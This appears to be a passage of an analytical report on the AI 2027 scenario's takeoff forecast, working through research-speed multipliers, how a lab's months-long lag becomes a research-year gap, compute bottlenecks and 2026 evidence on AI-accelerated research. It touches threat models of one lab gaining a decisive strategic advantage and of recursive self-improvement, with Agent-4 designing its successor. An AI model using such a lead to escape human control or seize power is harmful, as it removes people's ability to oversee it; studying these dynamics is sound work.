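An artificial superintelligence has to outclass the best person in a whole field, which is harder than outclassing the best person at one company. It also has to do this in every field, though the authors expect much of its skill to carry over from AI research. They treat this step as about 1.25 times as large as the previous one. The previous step multiplied speed by 10, so this one would multiply it by 10^1.25, or almost 18. They reduce this multiplier to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, so the total speed-up rises from 250 times to 2,000 times.

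These two multipliers are extrapolated from one survey of eight people to abilities well beyond any they had seen. The survey provides some evidence about differences between human researchers, but very little about how much an AI could gain by surpassing them.

### Where the 19 and 95 years come from

The later human-only times come from a simple model of diminishing returns. In this model, the value of an AI's work grows by a fixed factor each time total research doubles, so each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

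Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that humans would have put in about ten years of research at the 2025 rate by the time AI matched OpenBrain's median researcher. They estimate that matching the best researcher would take five more years at that rate, which increases the total by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. Becoming a superintelligent AI researcher takes two further jumps the size of the one from median to best, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, which adds about 19 years of research.

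The result of 19 depends heavily on the five-year estimate, for which the authors give a range of 1 to 25 years. One year would reduce the result to just over 2, and ten years would raise it to 60.

The last step uses the same method and is about 1.5 times as large. The formula gives about 80 years with the median values, while the simulation, which also uses their ranges, gives 95. At the top of the range, humans would need a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is probably too long, but say progress could conceivably slow dramatically if nobody added compute.

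The authors are more optimistic about returns to research than Tom Davidson, whose earlier model they adapted. In their main example, each doubling of total research effort produces about four doublings in the speed of progress. Davidson's best guess for the equivalent figure was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. A figure above 1 means progress keeps accelerating, so Davidson's figures also allow an intelligence explosion.

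Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power new algorithms need to do what old ones did, and that this measure misses some of the value of entirely new abilities. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer program.

### The forecast's dates and the story's

The story's dates are close to those the formula gives when every stage takes its median human-only time. If OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder in mid-March 2027, the formula gives a multiplier of 10 in June and 25 in early August, a superintelligent AI researcher in late November, and artificial superintelligence in January 2028. In the story, the multiplier also reaches 10 in June and 25 in August, and superintelligence arrives a month earlier, in December.

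The AI Futures Project gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4 in the story but 5 in the forecast. In a note to the story, they call 4 an uncertain best guess and refer to the forecast for the reasoning, but they don't explain why the numbers differ. Starting from 4 instead of 5 would delay the superhuman AI researcher by only about three weeks.

The forecast's median date for superintelligence, April 2028, is later than the story's date because delays can be much larger than time savings. No stage can take less than zero time, but either of the last two could take decades, and one such delay is enough to put off superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland also kept changing the forecast after they had fixed the story's dates, which they considered nearly as plausible as their medians.

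### What the authors measured and what they guessed

In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They think this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to settle the question by extending past trends.

The evidence they collected is mainly the survey of eight friends, the poll of six safety researchers and Forethought's five interviews. They also ran a Twitter poll with 185 responses, in which the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times faster. All of these are opinions about situations nobody had experienced. There is even less evidence for the human-only times. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland roughly extended them to the later milestones. On AXRP, Lifland called these times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even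 to know how to ask people about them.

The forecast's date ranges are wide, but they leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation keeps these fixed while varying the human-only times, although estimates from the survey method alone ranged from 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher. If all four multipliers were half as large, every stage would take twice as long. The simulation also leaves out growth in compute, which would make progress faster.

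### The outside forecasters' slower estimate

The authors also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for their own estimates. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, put the group's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder at 2033, later than Lifland's or Jurkovic's.

The forecasters also expected slower progress than the authors did after that milestone. Four gave a combined median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with the authors' 0.3. Three estimated a year for the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, if the previous milestone arrived in 2027. The authors' median was again 0.3 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland report no outside estimate for the final step to artificial superintelligence.

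The forecasters thought that this second step would take humans alone 11.5 years, compared with the authors' 19, so they must have expected AI to help much less. Dividing the human-only time by the calendar time gives an average speed-up of about 12 for the forecasters and more than 60 for the authors. These figures are rough because each divides one median by another.

The forecasters also thought a very long delay was less likely. They gave a 10% chance that the second step would take more than 2.1 years, whereas the authors' model gave a 10% chance of more than 56 years. Lifland now expects a slower overall pace than he did before, with about two years between fully automated coding and superintelligence.

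## How a lag of months becomes a gap of research-years

AI 2027's multipliers describe how fast OpenBrain moves. Adding up that speed over the length of DeepCent's lag gives the distance between the two labs. The calculation below is this report's own, and it combines AI 2027's multipliers and lags with a few simplifying assumptions.

### Two ways to measure a lead

Kokotajlo (2019) confused time with distance in an earlier argument about AI races, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He supposed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, he reasoned, a lead of between four months and three years should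 be worth as much as those 30 years.

Kokotajlo originally thought that a leading AI project could build a large lead by keeping its discoveries secret. A project with more ideas finds new ones faster, so the leader's stock of ideas would grow faster than everyone else's. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called this reasoning a big mistake, because a growing lead in ideas need not be a growing lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them increases, but if one car started three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed. When everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

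The scenario in AI 2027 requires only the capability gap to grow, not the time lag. DeepCent can stay two months behind OpenBrain throughout 2027 and still end the year much further behind in capability than it began.

### The gap and the lag as equations

Suppose that either lab would make one research-year of progress per calendar year without AI. A lab with a multiplier of 10 then makes ten research-years of progress per year. Write P(t) for the leader's total progress by date t. A follower with a lag of ℓ has now reached the point that the leader had reached at date t − ℓ, so

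gap = P(t) − P(t − ℓ) = leader's average speed over the lag × ℓ.

The gap is the research the leader has done since it was at the follower's current level. If the lag stays the same while the leader's research becomes ten times faster, the gap becomes ten times as large.

OpenBrain is accelerating, so the calculation has to use its average speed over the two months. Its multiplier is 25 in August 2027 but was lower for most of that period, so the gap is smaller than the 4.2 research-years that two months at 25 would give.

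A second equation shows how the lag itself changes. If v is the leader's speed and w the follower's, then

change in lag = 1 − w(t) ÷ v(t − ℓ),

in months per month. This comes from setting the follower's progress equal to P(t − ℓ) and differentiating both sides. Each month that goes by adds a month to the lag, and the follower subtracts however much of the leader's past it manages to repeat. If it repeats a month of the leader's work in a month, the lag doesn't change. If it repeats only half a month's work, the lag grows by half a month.

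A follower has to match the speed at which the leader made the same progress earlier. The leader's present speed does not appear in this equation, so the follower's task is much easier if the leader has since accelerated.

### The gap in the scenario

To apply the first equation, we assume that OpenBrain's multiplier grows at a steady percentage rate between the dates for which the AI Futures Project gives a figure. The story gives no multiplier for November 2027, so we use 250, the forecast's figure for the superintelligent AI researcher, which the story places in that month.

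| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier at the start and end of the lag | Gap in research-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 to 2.1 | 0.9 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 2.7 |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 25 to 250 | 24 |

Between the first row and the last, the lag halves but the gap grows about 27-fold, almost entirely because OpenBrain accelerates. If DeepCent had stayed two months behind in November instead of falling three months behind, the gap would still have been about 21 research-years.

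The last figure is the least certain because it depends on how the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. AI 2027 also gives multipliers of 50 for September and 70 for October, which imply slower progress for most of the period. Using them lowers the gap to about 20 research-years. The forecast's simulation raises the multiplier as research is completed rather than as time passes. Under that rule, three months would yield only about 16 research-years, which is still about 18 times the gap in mid-2026.

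These figures count only algorithmic progress. Since algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress, the November gap equals about 12 years of ordinary progress. This conversion leaves out DeepCent's shortage of chips, which would limit how many copies of its AI it could run even if it had OpenBrain's algorithms.

### Whether the story's lags are consistent

Because Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same baseline for every lab, DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August 2027 means its AIs are about as good as OpenBrain's were in June.

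If the two labs also had equal unaided speeds, DeepCent would be working in August at OpenBrain's June pace. The ratio in the lag equation would be 1, and DeepCent would stay two months behind indefinitely. A pure delay therefore explains the August figures but not the three-month lag in November. To fall another month behind in three months, DeepCent has to cover the same ground at two-thirds of OpenBrain's earlier speed.

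DeepCent's smaller stock of chips could slow it by about that much. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenfold cut in compute reduces research speed to 40% of normal, which implies that a lab with half the compute works at about 76% of normal speed. If DeepCent uses only three-quarters of China's chips, OpenBrain has about 2.7 times as many as DeepCent, which then works at 67% of normal speed. At these speeds, a two-month lag in August grows to between 2.7 and 3.0 months by November.

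This agreement is encouraging but rests on a guess about human researchers. AIs also need chips to run, so a shortage might hurt an automated lab more than one staffed by humans. However, OpenBrain had somewhat fewer chips when it was at DeepCent's level, so DeepCent's disadvantage is smaller than the August comparison suggests.

The AI Futures Project puts DeepCent's pace in August at half of OpenBrain's, which doesn't fit the story's prediction that DeepCent's lag will grow. Half of OpenBrain's speed of 25 is 12.5, which is faster than OpenBrain was going in June, so the lag should be shrinking by about a week every month. Adjusting DeepCent's multiplier of 10 for its shortage of chips gives a speed of about 7, less than a third of OpenBrain's, and at that speed the lag does grow.

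Leaks would slow the lag's growth or shrink the lag, because DeepCent would progress faster if it could take ideas that OpenBrain had to discover. The calculation assumes no new leaks after August, when the wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy.

### What a research-year is worth

A gap of 24 research-years may be a smaller capability gap than it sounds, because a research-year does not add a fixed amount of capability. As the easy discoveries run out, the research-years that OpenBrain completes in November 2027 each add less than those it completed in 2026.

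The gap grows much less when measured in the forecast's milestones than in research-years. The four milestones, from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, are about 4, 19 and 95 research-years apart. In August, the gap of 2.7 research-years is about two-thirds of the distance between the first two milestones. In November, OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI researcher and DeepCent has roughly the superhuman AI researcher that OpenBrain had in August, so the gap is one milestone. It has grown ninefold in research-years, to 24, but only by about half in milestones. On the last step, to artificial superintelligence, 24 research-years would cover only a quarter of the distance.

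A lead of one milestone is still large at that level. OpenBrain's AIs would speed up its research 250 times, compared with 25 times for DeepCent's AIs with the same staff and chips. The equivalent speedups are 25 and 10 times in August, and about 2.1 and 1.5 times in mid-2026. OpenBrain's advantage in the quality of its AI researchers therefore rises from 1.4 times to 2.5 times and then to 10 times. This gap widens much less than the gap measured in research-years.

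In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows in research-years between August 2027 and February 2028 but shrinks as a ratio of research speeds. OpenBrain's Safer-2 matches the October version of Agent-4 in January, which suggests a multiplier of about 70, and Safer-3 reaches 200 in February. At a steady rate of growth, OpenBrain would have passed DeepCent's February multiplier of 150 only about eight days before reaching 200. Those eight days are worth about four research-years, more than DeepCent's two-month lag was worth in August. But OpenBrain's multiplier is only a third higher than DeepCent's in February, whereas in August it was two and a half times as high.

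Human research-years eventually stop working as a unit. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AIs to make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No number of human research-years would produce such a discovery, so the multiplier in that field would be infinite. They admit they aren't sure how to handle this.

Research-years are also not comparable to the 30 years in Kokotajlo's historical argument. A navy 30 years ahead had better ships, guns and engines, and factories to build them, whereas OpenBrain in November 2027 has better algorithms. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) describes the arrival of superintelligence as a datacenter full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world, and turning that into weapons or factories takes more time.

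### When a fixed lag stops producing a wider gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland's model of diminishing returns is a reason to measure the gap in doublings of total research instead. In the model, OpenBrain has accumulated about 15 research-years when it gets a superhuman AI researcher, and about 34 when it gets a superintelligent one. DeepCent is therefore a little over one doubling behind in November. In August, when it had about 12 research-years to OpenBrain's 15, it was about 0.3 doublings behind.

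If every doubling takes the same time, a follower that stays three months behind is always the same number of doublings behind, even though the gap in research-years keeps growing. The gap in doublings grows only if each doubling is quicker than the one before.

How much a fixed lag in months widens the research gap depends on how much each doubling of total research speeds up further research. In the forecast's main example, one doubling of research produces four doublings of speed. Progress is then 16 times as fast, so the next doubling takes an eighth as long even though it requires twice as much work. With Davidson's later estimate of 1.2 doublings of speed, the next doubling takes 87% as long, so the same lag covers only about 15% more of a doubling each time. If a doubling of research produces less than one doubling of speed, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a follower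 with a fixed lag gradually closes the gap, measured in doublings.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly weighs the gain in research productivity from better AI against the increasing difficulty of each further improvement. It also includes the delay before an improvement starts to speed up research. That delay could matter a great deal in AI 2027, where the multiplier goes from 10 to 25 in two months. If a lab needed two months to train a new model and put it to work, OpenBrain couldn't accelerate that quickly, and DeepCent's two-month lag would leave it less far behind.

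A given lag produces a larger capability gap when the takeoff is faster. At one point in the story, DeepCent is three months behind and OpenBrain has just taken three months to reach a new milestone, so the gap is one milestone. According to AI 2027, progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower. The same step would then take 15 months, and a three-month lag would be about a fifth of a milestone.

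Alexander makes the same comparison for open-weight models, which he puts a year or two behind the leading companies. The scenario's takeoff also lasts a year or two, so a lag that was only inconvenient in 2025 would cover nearly all of it. When the leading companies' AIs pass human level, open-weight models are only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025.

### What happens if progress reaches a limit

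No technology improves forever, and a leader that has reached a limit can't get further ahead. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that humans halve every year, with ten halvings left before a hard limit. Suppose we add a second lab, and the leader's multiplier jumps from 1 to 100 two months before the follower's does.

| Days after the leader's jump | Halvings the leader has left | Halvings the follower has left | Follower's cost relative to the leader's |
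|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.2 | 1.1 times |
| 37 | 0 | 10.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 61 | 0 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 79 | 0 | 5 | 32 times |
| 97 | 0 | 0 | Equal |

The follower stays two months behind throughout. The cost gap starts at about 12%, reaches a factor of 1,000 within five or six weeks, and disappears two months after the leader reaches the limit. The leader's costs are lower by a factor of at least 32 for about two months, the length of the lag. In a race with a limit, a lag of months therefore gives the leader an advantage that is temporary, however large that advantage becomes.

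If OpenBrain had reached a limit in November 2027, DeepCent would have caught up in February 2028 by repeating OpenBrain's progress at the same speed. At two-thirds of that speed, it would have taken about six weeks longer. The story describes a limit of this kind in September, when OpenBrain is about to exhaust what it can achieve with Agent-4's basic design. Agent-4 then develops a substantially different design for Agent-5, so OpenBrain never stalls while DeepCent catches up.

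Catching up can also take longer than the lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that stops, for example under an agreement to pause, while a follower continues. Part of the follower's speed comes from its own work and part from the leader's example, and the second part fades as the gap closes. If u is the borrowed speed divided by the follower's own speed at the start, the catch-up time divided by the original lag is

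(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

With no borrowing, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The paper uses estimates from the AI Futures Project of a four-to-eight-month lead and a catch-up time of roughly a year. For a six-month lead, the ratio is 2, which implies that the follower initially gets almost four times as much speed from the leader as from its own work. In the model, this figure follows from the two estimates, not from measurements of how much real companies borrow.

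How high the limit is matters more than whether there is one. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very uncertain about where the multiplier would stop rising. They have it reach 1,000,000 by 2035, but say the story would go much the same if it stopped at 1,000. They also compare two economic models. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, by default lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, a limit Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. Davidson's model allows a trillionfold improvement.

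In the training-cost example, those limits allow about 13 and 40 halvings. If each research-year halved costs, OpenBrain would use up 13 halvings by about the end of September 2027, before building Agent-5. DeepCent would catch up around the end of the year or soon afterwards, and neither lab could reach superintelligence through cheaper training alone. With 40 halvings, OpenBrain would still have room to improve in November. Both calculations leave out new abilities that the old methods could not have produced with any amount of computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these abilities to matter most.

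A temporary lead may be decisive if the leader can use it in time. Alexander compares the position to that of the United States when it had nuclear weapons and expected the Soviet Union to get them soon. The Americans could attack while they were certain to win, or wait and lose their advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack, but the United States chose to wait.

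## The objection that research would not speed up this much

The research gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent is roughly OpenBrain's multiplier times DeepCent's lag, so overstating the multiplier overstates the gap by the same proportion. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind. The table below shows the gap for that multiplier and for constant multipliers of 5 and 3. The last column converts each gap into months of ordinary AI progress, assuming that algorithms account for half of that progress and compute grows as usual.

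| OpenBrain's multiplier | Value of a two-month lead in research-years | Value in months of ordinary AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25, up from 10 two months earlier | 2.7 | 17 |
| 5, steady | 0.8 | 6 |
| 3, steady | 0.5 | 4 |

With a multiplier of 5 or less, a two-month lag would put DeepCent closer to OpenBrain than it was in mid-2026, when its six-month lag was worth 0.9 research-years. At a steady 5, OpenBrain would need almost four years to do the 19 research-years of work between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one, a step that takes three months in the story. A two-month lead would cover about 4% of that step.

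### Whether AI labour can replace compute

Once AI can do the research, a company can add huge numbers of AI researchers within weeks, but new chips take much longer to arrive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. If σ is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits the speed of research, and extra researchers stop helping.

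In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee by enough to imply a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

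That estimate treats all compute alike. But researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models have grown so quickly that each test costs more than it used to, even with cheaper chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

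Whitfill and Wu don't say which estimate is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' models shouldn't have changed the answer. Both estimates rely on a crude figure for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

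A simple calculation shows how much depends on σ. Suppose that a company's research labour grows 900-fold, because it has 30 times as many researchers and each thinks 30 times as fast. Its compute stays the same, and the two inputs start out equally important. With the type of formula that Whitfill and Wu use, research speeds up by a factor of

(½ + ½ × 900^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

| σ | Speed-up from 900 times the labour |
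|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 30 times |
| 2.58 | About 300 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 includes a factor of 2.5 for better researchers, which leaves about 10 for a workforce like this. They therefore already treat compute as a serious constraint, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. If σ were 0.5, the factor of 10 would fall to 2, and the total would fall from 25 to 5.

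So a fairly small change in σ would make the objection right, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fall well outside the disputed range, one above it and one below. Their data also come from years when companies were adding compute faster than staff. An intelligence explosion would add research labor faster than compute, on a scale no company has come near.

Later papers have added more possible bottlenecks without measuring them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a company needs compute to run its AI researchers and train new models as well as to do experiments, and that too little compute for any of these could slow it down. A shortage of people could also slow it down if AI can do only some of the work.

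*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on that last problem. In its model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks depend on one another, so cheap AI labour can't make up for the tasks AI can't do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so a favourable result would not answer the compute objection.

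Forethought, the research group whose interviews Kokotajlo and Lifland used, is more optimistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula in which σ is 1 and labour has a weight of 0.7, based on US National Science Foundation data in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. In this formula, 900 times the labour would make research almost 120 times faster, before any allowance for duplicated work. But the 70% is an average across the economy, and AI research may depend much more on compute.

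AI 2027 responds that better research taste gets more out of each experiment. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 account of its revised model, Lifland also argued that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could switch to research problems that need more thought and fewer experiments. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such problems there are or how much progress solving them would bring.

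### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Even with enough compute, research slows down if each discovery makes the next one much harder. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to

A^φ × F^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms so far and F is research effort. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects future progress, and if it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

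If AI labour can replace compute, this model produces an intelligence explosion when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it can't, φ alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without AI.

According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 study with Ege Erdil as lead author found that the first condition might hold, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

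Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement on a podcast in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil said they differed mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which AIs with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data keep finding much more efficient ways to use them. This feedback loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect this and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

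In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run the research group Epoch AI together, argued that AGI was another three decades away. By November 2026 Erdil had already moved to a much earlier date, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

On the other side, Tom Davidson and Houlden made Forethought's main quantitative case for a software-driven explosion. According to the AI Futures Project, they mainly measured gains in computing efficiency, then raised their estimate to account for abilities that older methods could not produce at all. Davidson's later figure of 1.2 doublings of speed per doubling of research is so close to the threshold of 1 that a modest error could reverse the conclusion.

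### titotal's critique of the forecasting model

The AI 2027 website presents date ranges and simulations, which can make the forecasts look more solid than their inputs. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines AI 2027's model for forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive. titotal worked through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and concluded that its structure was poorly justified.

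Much of the critique was about the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of coding task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the previous one. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first, so a first doubling of six months leads to an infinite time horizon within five years, however short the initial horizon was.

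The AI Futures Project defends the general shape of the curve. It expects AIs to eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which by definition would give them an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a fair argument for a curve of that kind, but it doesn't show that the bend comes in 2027 rather than 2040.

Lifland released an updated model while titotal was finishing the article, and titotal thought it fixed some problems but left most in place. Lifland's broader defence was that publishing even a badly flawed model let other people see the reasoning behind it, criticise it and build on it.

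titotal's critique bears mainly on the year, and OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 could still be right if superhuman coders arrived in 2035. But the timelines model also included a research speed-up from AIs weaker than a superhuman coder, and the authors later decided that this speed-up had been much too large.

### The revised model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's new model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher and the third with superintelligence. The same equations apply throughout, and unlike the original takeoff forecast, they include continued growth in the company's compute.

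With Lifland's median estimates, the new model predicts the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model predicted January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, or September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The AI Futures Project breaks the larger difference, about five years, into four parts.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-up before AI automates all coding | 2 years |
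| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Limits on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |

Two of these changes incorporate much of the critics' argument. The old timelines model counted labour as the only input to better software, leaving out experiments, and did not properly account for discoveries getting harder. Part of the two-year delay comes from fixing a bug that had exaggerated how much AIs would help before they became superhuman coders.

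The new model also predicts slower progress after the superhuman coder. In the original takeoff forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about two-thirds as long as the one before. The new estimate uses data on how quickly AIs have passed through the human range at other skills. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last.

If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings would take about six months at the old rate and more than four years at the new one. A follower two months behind would start one doubling behind in either case. At the new rate, the tenth doubling would take about ten months, so a two-month lag would then be only about a fifth of a doubling.

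This calculation understates how fast progress is in the new model, because it leaves out the contributions of more compute and better coding. The simulations also vary widely. In 38% of them, better research taste is enough to make each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the original forecast. Overall, the model gives a 38% chance that the takeoff will be as fast as the original forecast's median.

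Lifland made a further adjustment, partly because the model leaves out AIs that automate chip production and the wider economy. He put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He therefore thought it would probably take longer than the nine months in the story. Kokotajlo called the model the best available but trusted its takeoff speed less than its dates, and he didn't expect much new evidence about that speed within a year.

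### How much faster people are working

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about coding or the work of individual researchers, rather than the speed of research as a whole.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on coding by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. By February, METR considered the results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refuse are probably the ones it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

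Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the experiment gave a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. They treat 1.04 as close to a lower bound.

Surveys give higher figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much the tools multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These figures can differ because people can use AI to do more low-value work quickly. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw some reasons to think these answers were too high.

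Anthropic's staff report the largest gains. Lifland and colleagues note that the staff's average estimate of the coding speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. METR (2026) had warned in a review of the company's February risk report that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

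Kokotajlo's own median estimate in August was that AI doubled coding speed. He thought the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. A simple extrapolation from these figures puts the automated coder in May 2028.

### How much faster research is going

Measuring progress itself avoids the problem of self-reports but makes the cause harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies could have developed these models without AI doing any of the research.

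In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic's strong new model, Mythos, might owe its performance to an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

The best evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About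 Twice as Fast*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

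These numbers are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from every developer gave only 1.4. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

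Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check why METR attributes so much of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for judging the compute objection.

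Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

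### From faster progress back to a multiplier

METR's figure of about 2 covers AI progress as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with OpenBrain's multiplier, which covers only algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure to a multiplier for algorithms alone. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

If better algorithms have doubled the pace of overall progress, algorithmic progress itself must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. The labour speed-up also has to keep growing to maintain the pace, because faster research ups the rate at which easy discoveries are used up. Cotra therefore estimates that the labour speed-up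 is about 10 times today, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Those numbers fit the forecast's assumptions about compute fairly well. The σ of 0.83 that reproduces Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 10 also turns 12 times the labour into about 3 times the algorithmic progress. But this is weak confirmation, because the 12 is self-reported and the 3 is the top of Cotra's range.

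The lowest multiplier in the objection, 3, is harder to defend as a permanent ceiling. If AI already makes Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast, a ceiling of 3 would mean that AI's contribution has almost stopped growing while people still do part of the research. A ceiling of 5 is more plausible, because nobody has yet observed a company in which AI does all the research, and compute for experiments could become a much tighter limit before AI reaches that point.

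### The authors' forecasts in 2026

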